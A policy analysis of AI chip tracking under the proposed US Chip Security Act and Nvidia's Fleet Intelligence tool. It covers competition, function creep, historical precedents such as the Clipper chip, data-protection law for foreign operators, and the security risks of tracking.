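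Johnston was deciding only whether the case could proceed, and the case never reached a verdict. On 18 May 2026 he gave preliminary approval to a $99 million settlement with farmers who had sued separately. Arnold & Porter's *John Deere’s $99 Million Settlement and the Accelerating State Right-to-Repair Landscape* (2026) notes that the settlement contains no finding of wrongdoing. Willie Cade, a right-to-repair campaigner, calculated for 404 Media that each farmer would get about $395, less than the price of one dealer visit.

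The FTC settlement of 8 July 2026 should change more, because it requires Deere to offer owners and independent mechanics the same repair tools as its dealers for 10 years on "fair and reasonable" terms, including the ability to pair new electronic components, according to AgWeb's *FTC Orders John Deere Provide Repair Software and Diagnostic Tools to Farmers*. Deere must also release future tools to outsiders once more than half of its US dealerships have them, and its dealers may not retaliate against owners who do their own repairs.

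Johnston's reasoning could apply to chips. Nvidia could control the trade in used chips without taking part in it if it decided which chips passed. One part of the Deere case would be harder to repeat, because the judge relied on the idea that farmers can't easily foresee a tractor's lifetime repair costs, and cloud companies have lawyers and analysts to estimate such costs. But even they can't plan for a condition that the vendor announces after they have bought the chips. Delay would be a bigger problem, because the farmers' case dates from 2022 and took four years to settle, and an AI chip would be several generations old by then.

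### Would a legal mandate excuse the vendor?

A mandate would make some of this conduct easier to defend. If Commerce ordered Nvidia to refuse verification when a chip's new owner was unknown, Nvidia could cite the order if sued. If Commerce required only that every chip be verified, and Nvidia chose to charge $5,000 for each change of owner, the fee would be much harder to defend because it was Nvidia's own decision.

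The difficult cases are in between. For example, Nvidia might argue that a check is reliable only if its own technicians have done all the repairs. American courts rarely treat regulation as a complete exemption from competition law, but a judge would hesitate to overrule a security decision that the government had accepted, particularly if the evidence was secret. The June text doesn't address transfer fees or access for independent repairers. Commerce could fill this gap by writing rules that require vendors to verify any lawful owner's chip on equal terms.

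Nvidia has less legal protection for its current requirement, because it imposed Fleet Intelligence on foreign neoclouds before Congress had made tracking compulsory. It can argue that the tool supports BIS audits, but that is a weaker defense than complying with a legal order.

A mandate could also help Nvidia against smaller chip makers. IAPS estimates that a landmark network costs up to $12.5 million a year. At that cost, a vendor with a million chips abroad would pay $12.50 per chip a year, while a start-up with 5,000 would pay $2,500. A shared network would remove most of this advantage.

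Competition authorities were examining Nvidia before it had its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. The company disclosed in 2024 that regulators in the European Union, Britain and China had asked about its GPU sales and how it allocated supply. That December, China's market regulator began investigating whether Nvidia had broken the conditions of its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, and in September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding against the company. The regulators' questions about supply concern the power that now makes it hard for customers to refuse monitoring.

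### American and foreign clouds

The clearest commercial effect of tracking so far is unequal treatment of customers. Nvidia's requirement exempts American neoclouds, presumably even at their European sites. Nvidia is open about its general preference, and told IANS that it has always supported "first and best access" to leading American chips for customers in the United States and allied countries (*Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026).

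The June text could create a similar division in law by letting US-headquartered companies vouch for their own chips. Companies that do so must keep control of the chips, including their disposal and at least some repairs. The wording is ambiguous about which repairs. It may require a company to supervise every repair, which would leave little room for independent workshops, or only to control the repairs it performs or directly supervises.

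Much depends on how Commerce decides which foreign companies are reliable enough to do the same. The gap would nearly disappear if it approved them quickly and by published criteria, but deciding case by case would make approval a favour it could withhold.

Other restrictions depend on the country. According to Martin, BIS's November rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher risk of diversion. Nvidia reportedly told Dell, Supermicro and other server makers to suspend shipments to all of these countries except Brazil (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*). A country-wide halt can also hurt American clouds that are building there, but they usually have sites elsewhere that they can use instead, which a Malaysian neocloud may lack.

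Delays like these probably cost more than the checks themselves. Faisal gives the rental price of a B300 as $7.19 an hour. If a neocloud has to wait 30 extra days for 8,000 of them, and would have rented out 80% of the time available:

lost revenue = 8,000 chips × $7.19 × 720 hours × 0.8 ≈ $33 million

A customer that needs capacity now may sign a long contract with an American cloud provider, so the loss could continue after the chips arrive.

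One security argument for treating American companies differently is that US courts can reach their executives and assets more easily, so they have more to lose by lying to BIS. But the location of a company's headquarters is a crude measure of its honesty. Richard Rudometkin, the hardware supplier with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced additional compliance requirements. He couldn't yet tell whether these would slow his business.

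### What operators get in return

Operators also benefit from Fleet Intelligence's maintenance features. A large operator can lose far more from an interrupted training run than from disclosing its chips' temperatures.

Nvidia's record also counts against the idea that it wanted tracking for commercial advantage. Stanciuc notes that the company opposed tighter controls until recently, and it has a lot to lose from restrictions on its customers. Faisal cites an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that BIS's November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, far more than it could plausibly earn from resale fees. However, a company that opposed a rule could still exploit it once it applies.

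In their coverage of Fleet Intelligence, Martin, Stanciuc and IANS describe no case of Nvidia using the data to block a resale, refuse a repair or undercut a customer. This is only mildly reassuring, because the requirement is days old and a customer that depends on its next shipment has good reason not to complain in public.

Tracking could also help protect against theft. If chips were stolen, the owner could report their serial numbers, and the verifier could refuse to pass them for anyone else. The chips would then be worth less to any buyer who needed them to pass. The same power could block a lawful resale, so an operator's safety depends on whether the vendor can add a chip to the list of blocked chips without the owner's request.

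## Could a government turn tracking to other purposes?

A government could put a registry of AI chips to new uses by searching it for a different reason, without changing the chips. The June text of the Chip Security Act contains little to prevent this, although its sponsors have removed some of the broadest purposes in earlier drafts. No government yet runs a mandatory tracking system, so there is no record of abuse to examine. The available evidence comes from the bill's drafts, Nvidia's conduct and two older American disputes.

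### How a system acquires new uses

Surveillance scholars call this process function creep. It usually starts with a working system that somebody built for a good reason. Once the data exist, other people think of uses for them.

Once the government has paid for a tracking system for one purpose, using it for others costs very little. Suppose the United States spends $12.5 million a year, the top of the IAPS estimate, on landmark servers to catch smugglers. American trade negotiators then want to know how heavily a foreign state-owned company depends on American chips. With a registry, an analyst could find the answer in about two days. Otherwise the negotiators would need informants or a survey, and might not bother. CBO puts the average compensation of the BIS employees who would work on the Act at $240,000 a year, or slightly less than $1,000 per working day, so the answer would cost about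 $2,000. Officials would have to defend spending $12.5 million to help trade negotiators before Congress, but they wouldn't have to defend spending $2,000.

A new use of the records would also mostly affect foreign companies, because the June text exempts chips inside the United States. Those companies can't punish a member of Congress at the next election. Nvidia is their ally, because it loses sales if its customers object. But it mainly wants to sell chips, so it might accept a new use of the data in return for more export licences.

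Most operators would welcome some new uses, such as the police using the registry to return stolen chips. The complaint is about uses that nobody disclosed when the operator bought the chips and that no legislature approved.

### What would count as evidence?

The fear that a government will use tracking for other purposes is hard to disprove, so it helps to decide in advance what would confirm it. The best evidence would be a documented search of the records for a purpose unrelated to diversion, such as a search by a tax authority, or by an intelligence service trying to find a foreign defence ministry's data centre. A regulation that added a purpose, or an agreement to share the records with another agency, would also count. Keeping chips' locations for years after their owners had scrapped them would be weaker evidence, since Commerce might only have been careless.

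Critics should worry less if Commerce chose to receive only failed checks, or published several years of search logs containing only diversion cases. The ability to search a registry for other reasons doesn't prove that a government will misuse it, because every registry can be searched that way.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already shows how quickly a commercial tool can acquire a government purpose. In less than a year, it went from optional maintenance software to a compulsory tool for BIS audits of foreign neoclouds. The new use cost Nvidia little, and the neoclouds had no say. This isn't a case of government abuse, because a company made the decision in public and many people support the new purpose.

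The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN had made a similar argument about the trackers that companies use to follow shipments. Its article *Will your next chip come with a tracker?* warned that the Chip Security Act could turn a logistical tool into a geopolitical one. The article is unreliable on the bill itself, which it wrongly describes as providing for a remote kill switch.

### What changed between the drafts

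The Act's purposes were originally very broad. Huizenga's House bill of May 2025 would have required Commerce to study workload verification and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips work. Commerce would also have had to consider extra mechanisms that served "any national security or foreign policy objective" the Secretary thought appropriate, and to require any it found suitable. Under that wording, Commerce could have made exported chips report large training runs so that Washington could follow an ally's progress in AI, even if nobody suspected smuggling.

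The sponsors revised this in three later versions. The first, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), is a marked-up rewrite dated 15 July. Huizenga produced a discussion draft at the end of August and followed it with the June text ten months later.

| Provision | May 2025 | July 2025 | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the first rules must verify | Location | Location | Location | Whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip |
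| Study of workload verification and of changing how chips work | Yes | Apparently struck out | No | No |
| Study of "any other method" of preventing unauthorised use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Extra mechanisms for any national security or foreign policy objective | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| If Commerce finds suitable extra mechanisms | It must require them | It must require them | It must require them | It may require them |
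| Yearly study of how competitive foreign chips are | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Record of each chip's location and end-user | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who must supply information for the record | Licence holders | Licence holders | Licence holders | Almost anyone in the supply chain |

The bill's purposes have mostly narrowed, which counts against the idea that such systems only ever expand, at least while a bill is still in Congress and companies can lobby over it. The change in the first row particularly helps operators, because without disclosing where each chip is, they can show that none has gone to China.

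But some of the original breadth survives. Commerce could still study workload verification as "any other method", though an opponent could point out in court that Congress had considered naming it and removed the wording. The June text also starts with a study of ways to verify whether anyone has illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia without the necessary licence doesn't move them, so a check for illegal access would have to reveal something about who is using them. However, the first set of mandatory rules covers only diversion.

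The June text still gives foreign policy a role, though in a different form. Commerce may vary its requirements by region and by party in light of "foreign policy objectives" as well as the risk of diversion. It could demand daily electronic checks in one country and accept an annual declaration in a neighbouring one, even if smuggling were equally common in both. The US government could then offer lighter tracking as a reward in an unrelated negotiation.

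The sponsors also added a commercial purpose. Drafts since July 2025 require Commerce to assess each year how competitive foreign AI chips are with American ones. A list of who uses American chips, and where, would be very useful for this. If a Gulf company's fleet of Nvidia chips stopped growing, Commerce might suspect that it had started buying from Huawei.

### The record of every chip

The June text lets the Secretary of Commerce "maintain a record" of covered chips, including each chip's location and current end-user. The Secretary may also verify a chip's ownership and location in any manner the Secretary considers appropriate. Commerce doesn't have to use these powers, and with about ten extra employees it might prefer not to.

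The record could hold much more than the bill's main purpose requires. Faisal reports that on 3 December Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the measure, said chips should carry a tag "so we can tell what country it goes to". That would require recording only each chip's country. The chip's exact site and user's name would help investigators after a failed check, but Commerce could ask for them then.

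"End-user" is also ambiguous, because the June text doesn't define it. If it means the company that runs the data centre, the record lists operators and changes when chips change hands. If Commerce decided that the term included tenants, the record would become a list of cloud customers. BIS has a reason to want such a list because of its November rule on remote access.

The duty to supply information has expanded the most. The 2025 drafts applied it only to companies with an export licence or similar authorisation. The June text covers anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export or licensed transfer. Commerce could therefore ask the server maker, the reseller, the auditor or the firm that guards the building, and the operator might never know. The expansion came before June, as CBO had noted that the version the House committee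 approved in March would reach companies that need no licence. Because CBO expects these companies to have the information readily available, it expects their total costs to stay below $214 million a year, the threshold at which it classes a mandate on business as expensive.

Someone drafting the bill seems to have noticed that the power was vague. A bracketed note in the August 2025 draft reads, "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" Alternative wording nearby would have limited the information to a particular export, licence or application. The June text omits these alternatives and still describes a record of every covered chip's location and current user.

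Huizenga's June text also sets no date for deleting entries and places no specific limit on which agencies may see them. It directs Commerce to prioritise confidentiality only when developing enhanced mechanisms, so the instruction doesn't clearly cover the record. Commerce may use the record power only "in carrying out this subsection", but the same subsection includes the yearly study of foreign competitors. Commerce could therefore argue that the law already lets it use the record for industrial policy. A company could reply that the power appears under the heading "enforcement authority" and that studying competitors isn't enforcement.

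### Would companies keep the data?

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that the data would stay with companies unless they found a problem, and that government agencies would get no real-time feed.

The 2025 drafts required licence holders to contact BIS when they had credible information that a chip had been diverted, but none required a live feed to the government. Commerce could keep this arrangement under the June text by asking only for reports of failed checks.

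But all four versions also allow Commerce to keep its own record of chips that have passed every check. The supporters' account therefore describes one way Commerce could run the system, which the Act doesn't guarantee. Leaving the data with companies would also give limited protection if Commerce could demand it later, since Nvidia keeps a year of telemetry by default. Commerce's authority covers the information "needed to maintain the record", which wouldn't obviously include graphs of power use, but Commerce could plausibly request the identities, sites and users of chips.

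Congress could make the supporters' description accurate with a short amendment limiting the record to chips that fail a check. BIS would lose some ability to spot suspicious patterns among chips that pass, which is presumably the reason the power covers them.

### The Clipper chip

Critics often compare chip tracking to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993. The government wanted Americans to have secure telephones but also wanted police to be able to listen to calls when they had legal authority. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and designs codes for the government, developed the chip and its secret encryption method, Skipjack.

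Clipper relied on key escrow, which means that the government kept a copy of each chip's secret key. The computer scientist Blaze explains the design in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*. This key, called the unit key, was permanent, and two agencies each held one part of the copy. When one Clipper phone called another, the two agreed on a temporary session key to encrypt that call. Before they could talk, they had to exchange a Law Enforcement Access Field, a short block of data that contained the session key encrypted with the unit key, the chip's serial number, and a checksum. The receiving chip used the checksum to detect a damaged or missing block, and refused to decrypt the call if the checksum was wrong.

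To listen in, investigators would record the call and read the serial number in the access field. They would then get both parts of that chip's unit key from the two agencies, use the full key to unlock the session key, and decrypt the conversation.

This design could be repurposed because the unit key never changed. Once investigators had obtained it for one lawful wiretap, only official procedures prevented them from decrypting any other call they had recorded from the same phone, including calls no judge had authorised them to hear.

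In 1994, AT&T researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw in the access field. Its checksum was only 16 bits long, so a user could generate random access fields until one had a valid checksum, which would take about 65,536 (2¹⁶) attempts on average. The receiving chip would accept the fake, and the call would be properly encrypted, but investigators would recover a useless key.

Blaze tested this on a prototype Tessera card, which brought the same escrow system to computers. He had volunteered for the testing, according to a news report archived by EFF, a digital-rights group. An AT&T spokesman replied that Clipper was different because it produced the access field during a live call and the user couldn't reach it. The government's standards agency, NIST (1994), insisted that key escrow had met its basic design objective and emphasised that private buyers could choose whether to use it. Few did. Civil-liberties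 groups and technology companies opposed the system, anyone who wanted encryption could get it without giving the government a key, and Clipper was defunct by 1996.

The flaw Blaze found in Clipper is weaker evidence against chip tracking than it might seem. It let users escape surveillance but didn't help outsiders listen to anyone's calls. The closest equivalent today would be a smuggler faking a location check. Clipper also failed too early to show whether officials would have misused the stored keys.

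The Center for AI Safety Action Fund gives three reasons why the comparison with the Clipper chip fails. The most convincing is that location checks can't read anyone's data. Unlike a stolen Clipper key, which could decrypt private conversations, a chip's stolen location history couldn't be used to decrypt a customer's files or model.

The group also points out that Clipper needed special hardware, while a timed check needs only a software update. That makes tracking cheaper but also easier to expand. Americans could avoid Clipper by not buying a new phone, whereas a software update can reach chips that customers already own, and a later update can collect more data.

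Its last argument is that companies would run tracking openly, whereas Clipper was a classified government programme. The secrecy does differ, since the Act is public and Commerce's reports to Congress must be unclassified, although they may have classified annexes. The record power makes company control less certain. Tracking would also be compulsory for anyone who wanted to import a covered chip, whereas Clipper was voluntary for private users.

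### Intel's processor serial number

A dispute over Intel's Pentium III, a processor for personal computers, is closer to chip tracking because it concerned identity rather than the content of messages. In January 1999, shortly before the processor went on sale, Intel announced that each one would contain a unique 96-bit serial number that software could read. Intel expected companies to use the number to track their computers, and online shops to use it to help confirm that a customer was genuine.

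Privacy groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center, saw that the number could also be used to link people's activities. If a bookshop, a medical website and an employer all recorded it, they could combine their records and recognise the same computer, even if its owner had used a different name each time. The groups called for a boycott. Within a week of announcing the number, Intel promised to keep it off unless the owner turned it on.

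The German computer magazine *c't* soon made that promise look weaker by reporting that software could turn the number back on without the owner's knowledge. In 2000, Intel said it would leave the feature out of its next generation of processors.

An AI chip's certificate raises the same concern about linkability, and in some ways it is more powerful. Intel's chip only supplied a number, which dishonest software could replace with another. An AI chip's signed reports are much harder to fake, so a log of them is better evidence of which machine was involved. Intel also had no plan for a central record of every processor's location and user. Websites would have had to collect and share the numbers themselves.

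However, Intel's serial number could have done more harm to individuals. A home computer often belongs to one person, so the serial number could have linked that person's shopping to their medical searches, whereas a data-centre chip rarely identifies anyone.

Supporters of timed checks say that the chip's owner would control the software. Intel's customers received a similar assurance, but it depended on software that other people could get around. The owner of a tracked chip also could not switch the checks off without failing them.

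Opponents stopped both Clipper and the serial number within a few years, so neither is an example of successful repurposing. Those opponents were largely American voters and customers, who could complain to Congress or buy something else. Foreign operators of AI chips cannot vote in US elections and have fewer alternatives. A better precedent is the international bank-transfer system, which acquired a second use when the US Treasury searched its records after the attacks of September 2001.

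### Other governments that might want the records

Governments other than the United States could also misuse the records. A host state, meaning the country where the chips are, could order a local operator to hand over its copies of the reports. It might use them to tax large data centres, ration electricity or help a state-owned cloud company compete with private ones. A more hostile host could look for sites that serve a foreign ministry or a political opponent.

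A host state can already learn much of this by inspecting buildings, reading electricity bills and asking its customs service about imports. Tracking would add a dated, signed count of the chips at each site, which is more precise and harder for an operator to dispute. It would help a government with few inspectors more than one that already watches its data centres closely.

The records could also expose an operator to a government that has no authority over its building. A landmark server in Singapore is close enough to check a data centre in Johor, just across the Malaysian border. Singapore could require the server's host to disclose its log, even though the chips, their operator and perhaps all its customers were in Malaysia. The Malaysian government might have no say and might not find out.

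Efforts to protect a country's data from Washington could make this problem worse. The June text requires Commerce to propose ways of applying its rules in countries with data localisation laws, which require companies to store certain data within the country. If Commerce responded by letting companies store the tracking records locally, the United States would have less direct access to them. But the host government could seize them more easily, so a foreign company that trusted neither government would be no safer.

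Other chip-exporting countries could also copy the American system. If Washington can demand the location and user of every AI chip it allows abroad, Beijing can ask for the same information about Huawei's chips. If a cloud company bought from both countries to avoid depending on either, both governments would have records of its sites.

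## What does the law protect for operators outside the United States?

A foreign operator has the most legal protection before a chip's report leaves the operator's country. Once the report reaches an American vendor, US law keeps it from the public but does much less to keep it from the US government. The EU has newer laws on machine data, but they mostly cover foreign governments' demands for data stored in Europe, so they are poorly suited to a chip in Europe that sends its own report to the United States.

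Suppose a German neocloud runs 1,000 AI chips in Frankfurt. One chip sends a signed report to Nvidia, which later passes it to BIS.

| Where the report is | Who might obtain it | The operator's main protection |
|---|---|---|
| On the operator's server in Frankfurt | German authorities | The EU's Data Act and national secrecy laws |
| On its way to the United States | Intelligence agencies | Encryption |
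| On Nvidia's servers | Nvidia, and US agencies with a subpoena or order | The contract with Nvidia, and perhaps US law on stored data |
| In BIS's files | Other US agencies and congressional committees | A ban on publication |

### Before the report leaves Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about identifiable people. It doesn't protect data about companies as such, and a chip's report is about a machine. The GDPR may still apply to a few details, such as an administrator's name in a registry or a server named after an employee. The EU's highest court held in 2016 that a website visitor's network address can be personal data if the site has legal means of identifying the visitor, but a data centre's address normally identifies only a company. The operator could remove any personal details and send the rest, so the GDPR gives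 it little reason to refuse.

The EU Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, covers non-personal data. Article 32 requires cloud providers to take adequate steps to stop foreign governments from obtaining such data held in the EU when handing it over would conflict with EU or national law. A provider can comply with a foreign order that rests on an international agreement. Without such an agreement, it can comply only if the foreign legal system requires the order to be reasoned, proportionate and specific, and lets the provider object in a court that can take account of interests protected by EU law. Even then, the provider should hand over as little as possible.

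An American demand for the daily location of every chip in Frankfurt probably wouldn't count as specific, because it isn't aimed at any suspect. But Article 32 applies only if the data is in the EU and disclosing it would break some other law, such as one protecting trade secrets or defence information. If the neocloud's software sends reports to Nvidia, and BIS then asks Nvidia for them in California, no foreign government has demanded anything in Frankfurt. A regulator might still argue that the neocloud failed to take adequate steps when it installed the software. No court appears to have ruled on this.

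Another part of the Data Act requires a company that holds data from a connected product to have a contract with the user before it uses the non-personal data. The company also may not use the data to learn about the user's assets or economic situation in a way that undermines the user's commercial position. Where it applies, this rule seems to forbid Nvidia from studying a customer's utilisation before negotiating a price. The definition of a connected product excludes equipment whose main function is to process data for someone other than the user. A car maker that runs its own chips therefore has a good claim to this protection. A neocloud, the kind of company that Nvidia requires to use Fleet Intelligence, probably doesn't if it rents out all its chips.

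The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of hardware and software, limits data collection more broadly. Products may process only data, "personal or other", that are relevant and necessary for their intended purpose. A location check clearly requires a chip's identity and a timed reply, but not a record of how busy its video encoder was. However, the manufacturer largely defines the intended purpose. If Nvidia said that its software was for maintenance as well as compliance, a regulator would have to decide whether Nvidia may make customers accept both together.

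This limit takes effect with the Act's main requirements on 11 December 2027. Chips already on the EU market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them. An update that added compulsory tracking might count as a substantial modification if it changed the chip's intended purpose. Manufacturers have had to report serious security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting since 11 September 2026. The amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 concern how companies report incidents, not data minimisation. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act this month, Commerce's one-year deadline for requiring tracking will also fall in December 2027.

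### On the vendor's servers

The US Constitution gives the German neocloud almost no protection. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, but the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990) that it didn't protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from American agents. In 2020, the Court reasoned in a free speech case that foreign organisations operating abroad have no constitutional rights. A US subsidiary would have rights over its own records, though generally not over records it had given to another company. In 2018 the Court made an exception for long-term records of a mobile phone's location because people carry their phones everywhere, but it would be hard to argue that this reasoning applies to a chip bolted into a rack.

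Nvidia has constitutional rights of its own. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that when police demand to see a hotel's guest register, the hotel must have a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. Nvidia could make a similar argument about its customer records. The neocloud's privacy would then depend on Nvidia's willingness to fight the agency that grants its export licences.

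Storing the reports in Europe wouldn't help much if an American company held them. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US providers of communications and remote computing services must hand over data they control, wherever they store it, in response to a valid warrant, court order or subpoena. Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told the French Senate in June 2025 that he couldn't guarantee US authorities would never receive French data without France's approval. The Act lets a provider object that an order conflicts with foreign law, but only if the order seeks the contents of communications and the foreign country has an agreement with the US, as Britain and Australia do.

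If Fleet Intelligence is legally a remote computing service, which isn't clear, the neocloud also gains some protection, because the law that the CLOUD Act amended generally forbids such providers to volunteer customer records to the government. A US appeals court held in 2011 that this law protects foreigners too. But the law makes an exception for consent, and Nvidia could argue that any customer who enrols in a tool meant for BIS audits has agreed to disclosure. Whether Nvidia may volunteer records matters more now that it is setting up a national security team, which includes many former government employees, to deal with the intelligence community.

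BIS has little need for the CLOUD Act because the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* already lets it demand records from anyone subject to export-control law.

Intelligence agencies have a separate route, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). It lets them collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target, and US providers have to cooperate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The agencies select targets by identifiers such as email addresses, so a chip's daily report isn't an obvious thing to collect. But in 2024 Congress extended the duty to cooperate to "any other service provider" with access to equipment that may transmit or store communications. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, thinks this wording fits almost every American business. It could cover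 an American company that hosts a landmark server. The government has since narrowed how it applies the definition, but the details are classified, according to Restore the Fourth's *Scope of FISA Sec 702 ECSP Provision Narrowed but Remains Classified*. A foreign operator therefore can't tell which of its suppliers the law covers.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance continues. Anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that a court approved a year of collection in March, which by the Brennan Center's calculation lasts until 17 March 2027. Supporters want to revive the law through the same defence bill that may carry the Chip Security Act. Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) reports that they hope to do this even though the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the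 law. Reform might not help the German neocloud, because the warrant requirement that campaigners want would cover only searches for Americans' communications.

President Biden's 2022 order on electronic surveillance forbade collecting foreign companies' trade secrets to give American companies a commercial advantage. But it allowed collecting them for national security, and a president can revoke such an order without Congress's approval.

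### In BIS's files

Once BIS has the report, American law protects it well from public disclosure. Huizenga's June text applies the confidentiality clause of existing export-control law to the new tracking rules. That clause requires Commerce to withhold information it obtains through licensing, reporting requirements or enforcement, unless the Secretary decides that publishing it is in the national interest. If a rival of the German neocloud filed a freedom-of-information request for the number of chips in Frankfurt, Commerce would have to refuse it. In an earlier case published by Justia, the department argued that even the names of licence holders could reveal competitively significant information when combined with other facts.

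The same clause makes it easy to share the report within the government. Agencies that enforce export controls must give each other relevant information. Commerce may also share licensing or enforcement information with other agencies case by case, and the clause doesn't list acceptable reasons. Commerce could therefore answer trade negotiators' questions about a foreign company's chips without publishing anything. The chair or senior minority member of the responsible congressional committee can also request the information. The committee must keep confidential submissions secret unless the full committee votes that secrecy is against the national interest.

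The US government has long read such clauses this way. The Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* concluded that the confidentiality clause in an older export law barred disclosure to the public but not to other federal agencies, and that Commerce could pass information to law enforcement and intelligence agencies.

The neocloud would also have trouble challenging the rules in court. Companies normally challenge US regulations under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the June text extends an existing exemption from most of that act to cover tracking. Courts can still hear claims that an agency has violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers. A foreign operator can rarely make a constitutional claim, and a claim that the agency exceeded its powers is hard to win. An American vendor would have a better chance, if it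 chose to sue.

### China and Indonesia

Chinese law could block a report more directly. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without Chinese authorities' approval. In serious cases a company can be fined up to 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000) and lose its business licence. BIS would almost certainly count as a law enforcement body, since its agents can conduct searches and make arrests.

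A report sent to Nvidia is a harder case because Nvidia is a private company, but Chinese regulators could treat it as an indirect report to BIS. Companies also need a government security assessment before they send "important data" abroad. The definition varies by sector and region, and could plausibly include a list of the chips in a state telecoms network. On-site audits wouldn't avoid the problem, because American officials need the Chinese commerce ministry's cooperation to inspect a site in China.

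Indonesia, one of the five countries covered by BIS's November rule, treats public and private operators differently. Government Regulation 71 of 2019 requires public bodies to keep their systems and data in Indonesia unless the necessary storage technology isn't available there. Private companies may generally store data abroad if Indonesian authorities can still supervise them. So a private neocloud in Jakarta could probably send reports to Nvidia, while a ministry running the same chips might have to keep its reports in the country.

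### How the June text deals with foreign law

Commerce must explain how its rules apply in countries with data localisation or privacy laws, which could prevent some of these conflicts. Under the June text, it must provide "flexibility if such laws require novel or flexible approaches". Commerce could let the Indonesian ministry keep its logs in Indonesia and send only a signed statement that no chip is missing. It could also accept an audit by a local firm.

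But this flexibility isn't an exemption. Commerce has to address the problem in its proposed regulations, due nine months after enactment, and the June text has no rule for cases where no approach satisfies both countries. The instruction may also not cover the European laws that matter most. The GDPR is a data privacy law but rarely covers chip reports. The Data Act and the Cyber Resilience Act do cover machine data, but Commerce could decide that neither is about privacy or localisation. A conflict with foreign law also isn't grounds for waiving the tracking requirement, because the waiver depends on American competitiveness and national security.

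TechNet, an American technology industry group, warns that if the United States appears to claim jurisdiction over foreign-run infrastructure, other countries may adopt data localisation faster. The Commerce Department would then need to use its flexible approaches in more countries.

### When an operator can't obey both laws

US courts don't automatically excuse a company from producing evidence just because foreign law forbids disclosure. A 1968 French law prohibits giving foreign authorities commercial or technical information that could harm French sovereignty, security or essential economic interests. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that this law didn't stop an American court from ordering French companies to produce evidence. The Court said judges should weigh how important the information is, how specific the request is, whether there is another way to get the information,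 and each country's interests.

The penalties also favour obeying Washington. The June text treats a breach of the tracking rules as an export-control violation, for which the civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction. If the neocloud's 1,000 chips were in Paris and cost $30,000 each, the maximum American fine could be $60 million. The French law caps a company's fine at €90,000, though individuals also risk six months in prison. Losing access to new chips could cost more than either fine.

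An operator can do several things before it has to choose. It can ask Commerce to accept an audit instead of electronic reports, or to recognise it as reliable enough to vouch for its own chips. It can insist on a contract that limits what the vendor collects and requires the vendor to warn it about government requests where the law allows. If a foreign order reaches a cloud provider in the EU, the Data Act lets the provider ask a national authority whether the order meets the Act's conditions, and refuse if it doesn't. A written prohibition from the operator's government would carry more weight in an American court than the operator's own reading of the law. Defence operators have the strongest case, because disclosing a secret site to a foreign government may be a serious crime at home.

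The EU and the United States could resolve much of the conflict through an agreement on chip reports. It could give American requests the legal basis that the Data Act requires and limit how BIS uses the data it receives. Without an agreement, the first test may come after December 2027, if a European regulator decides that a vendor collects more data than a location check needs. No court has yet decided whether a duty under American law can make that data "necessary" under the Cyber Resilience Act.

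## Would tracking give attackers a new way in?

Tracking would give attackers some new targets, mainly the record of where chips are and the servers that check them. Someone who broke into these could steal information or make compliant chips fail their checks, but couldn't take over the chips. The most dangerous target, the key that signs Nvidia's firmware, already exists. The danger would be much greater if chips stopped working after a failed check, because a break-in could then shut down data centres.

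### The critics' argument

Nvidia bases its objection on defence in depth, the principle that a system should have several layers of protection so that no single flaw can bring it down. A legally required control in every chip would work against this, because one flaw would expose every customer. In its 2025 post against kill switches, Nvidia called a hardwired control "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and contrasted it with Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in ordinary processors that governments and companies hurried to fix.

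The Center for Cybersecurity Policy applies the argument to the Chip Security Act as introduced in 2025. It warns that the American government and military use the same chips as foreign customers, so an attacker who found a flaw in the tracking mechanism might locate sensitive machines or disable them. Older chips could keep the flaw after the rules improved, which would add work for security teams that already struggle with outdated products. The June text exempts chips inside the United States, but a vendor might still find it easier to put the same firmware in every chip.

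Both critics also cite the Clipper chip, which is a poor example because its known flaw helped users escape wiretaps and gave outsiders no access.

Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing the rule, which would burden its exports. Its trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's staff had told Representative Foster that tracking was feasible. A feasible system can still be insecure, but Nvidia now requires foreign neoclouds to use its own tracking tool, so it can hardly object to all tracking on security grounds.

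The Center is a non-profit with close ties to the law firm Venable. It coordinates the Cybersecurity Coalition, a group of technology companies whose members have included the chip maker Intel. Its article doesn't disclose who funds the Center's work. But the Center has long opposed encryption backdoors, including in Britain, so it didn't adopt its position for this bill.

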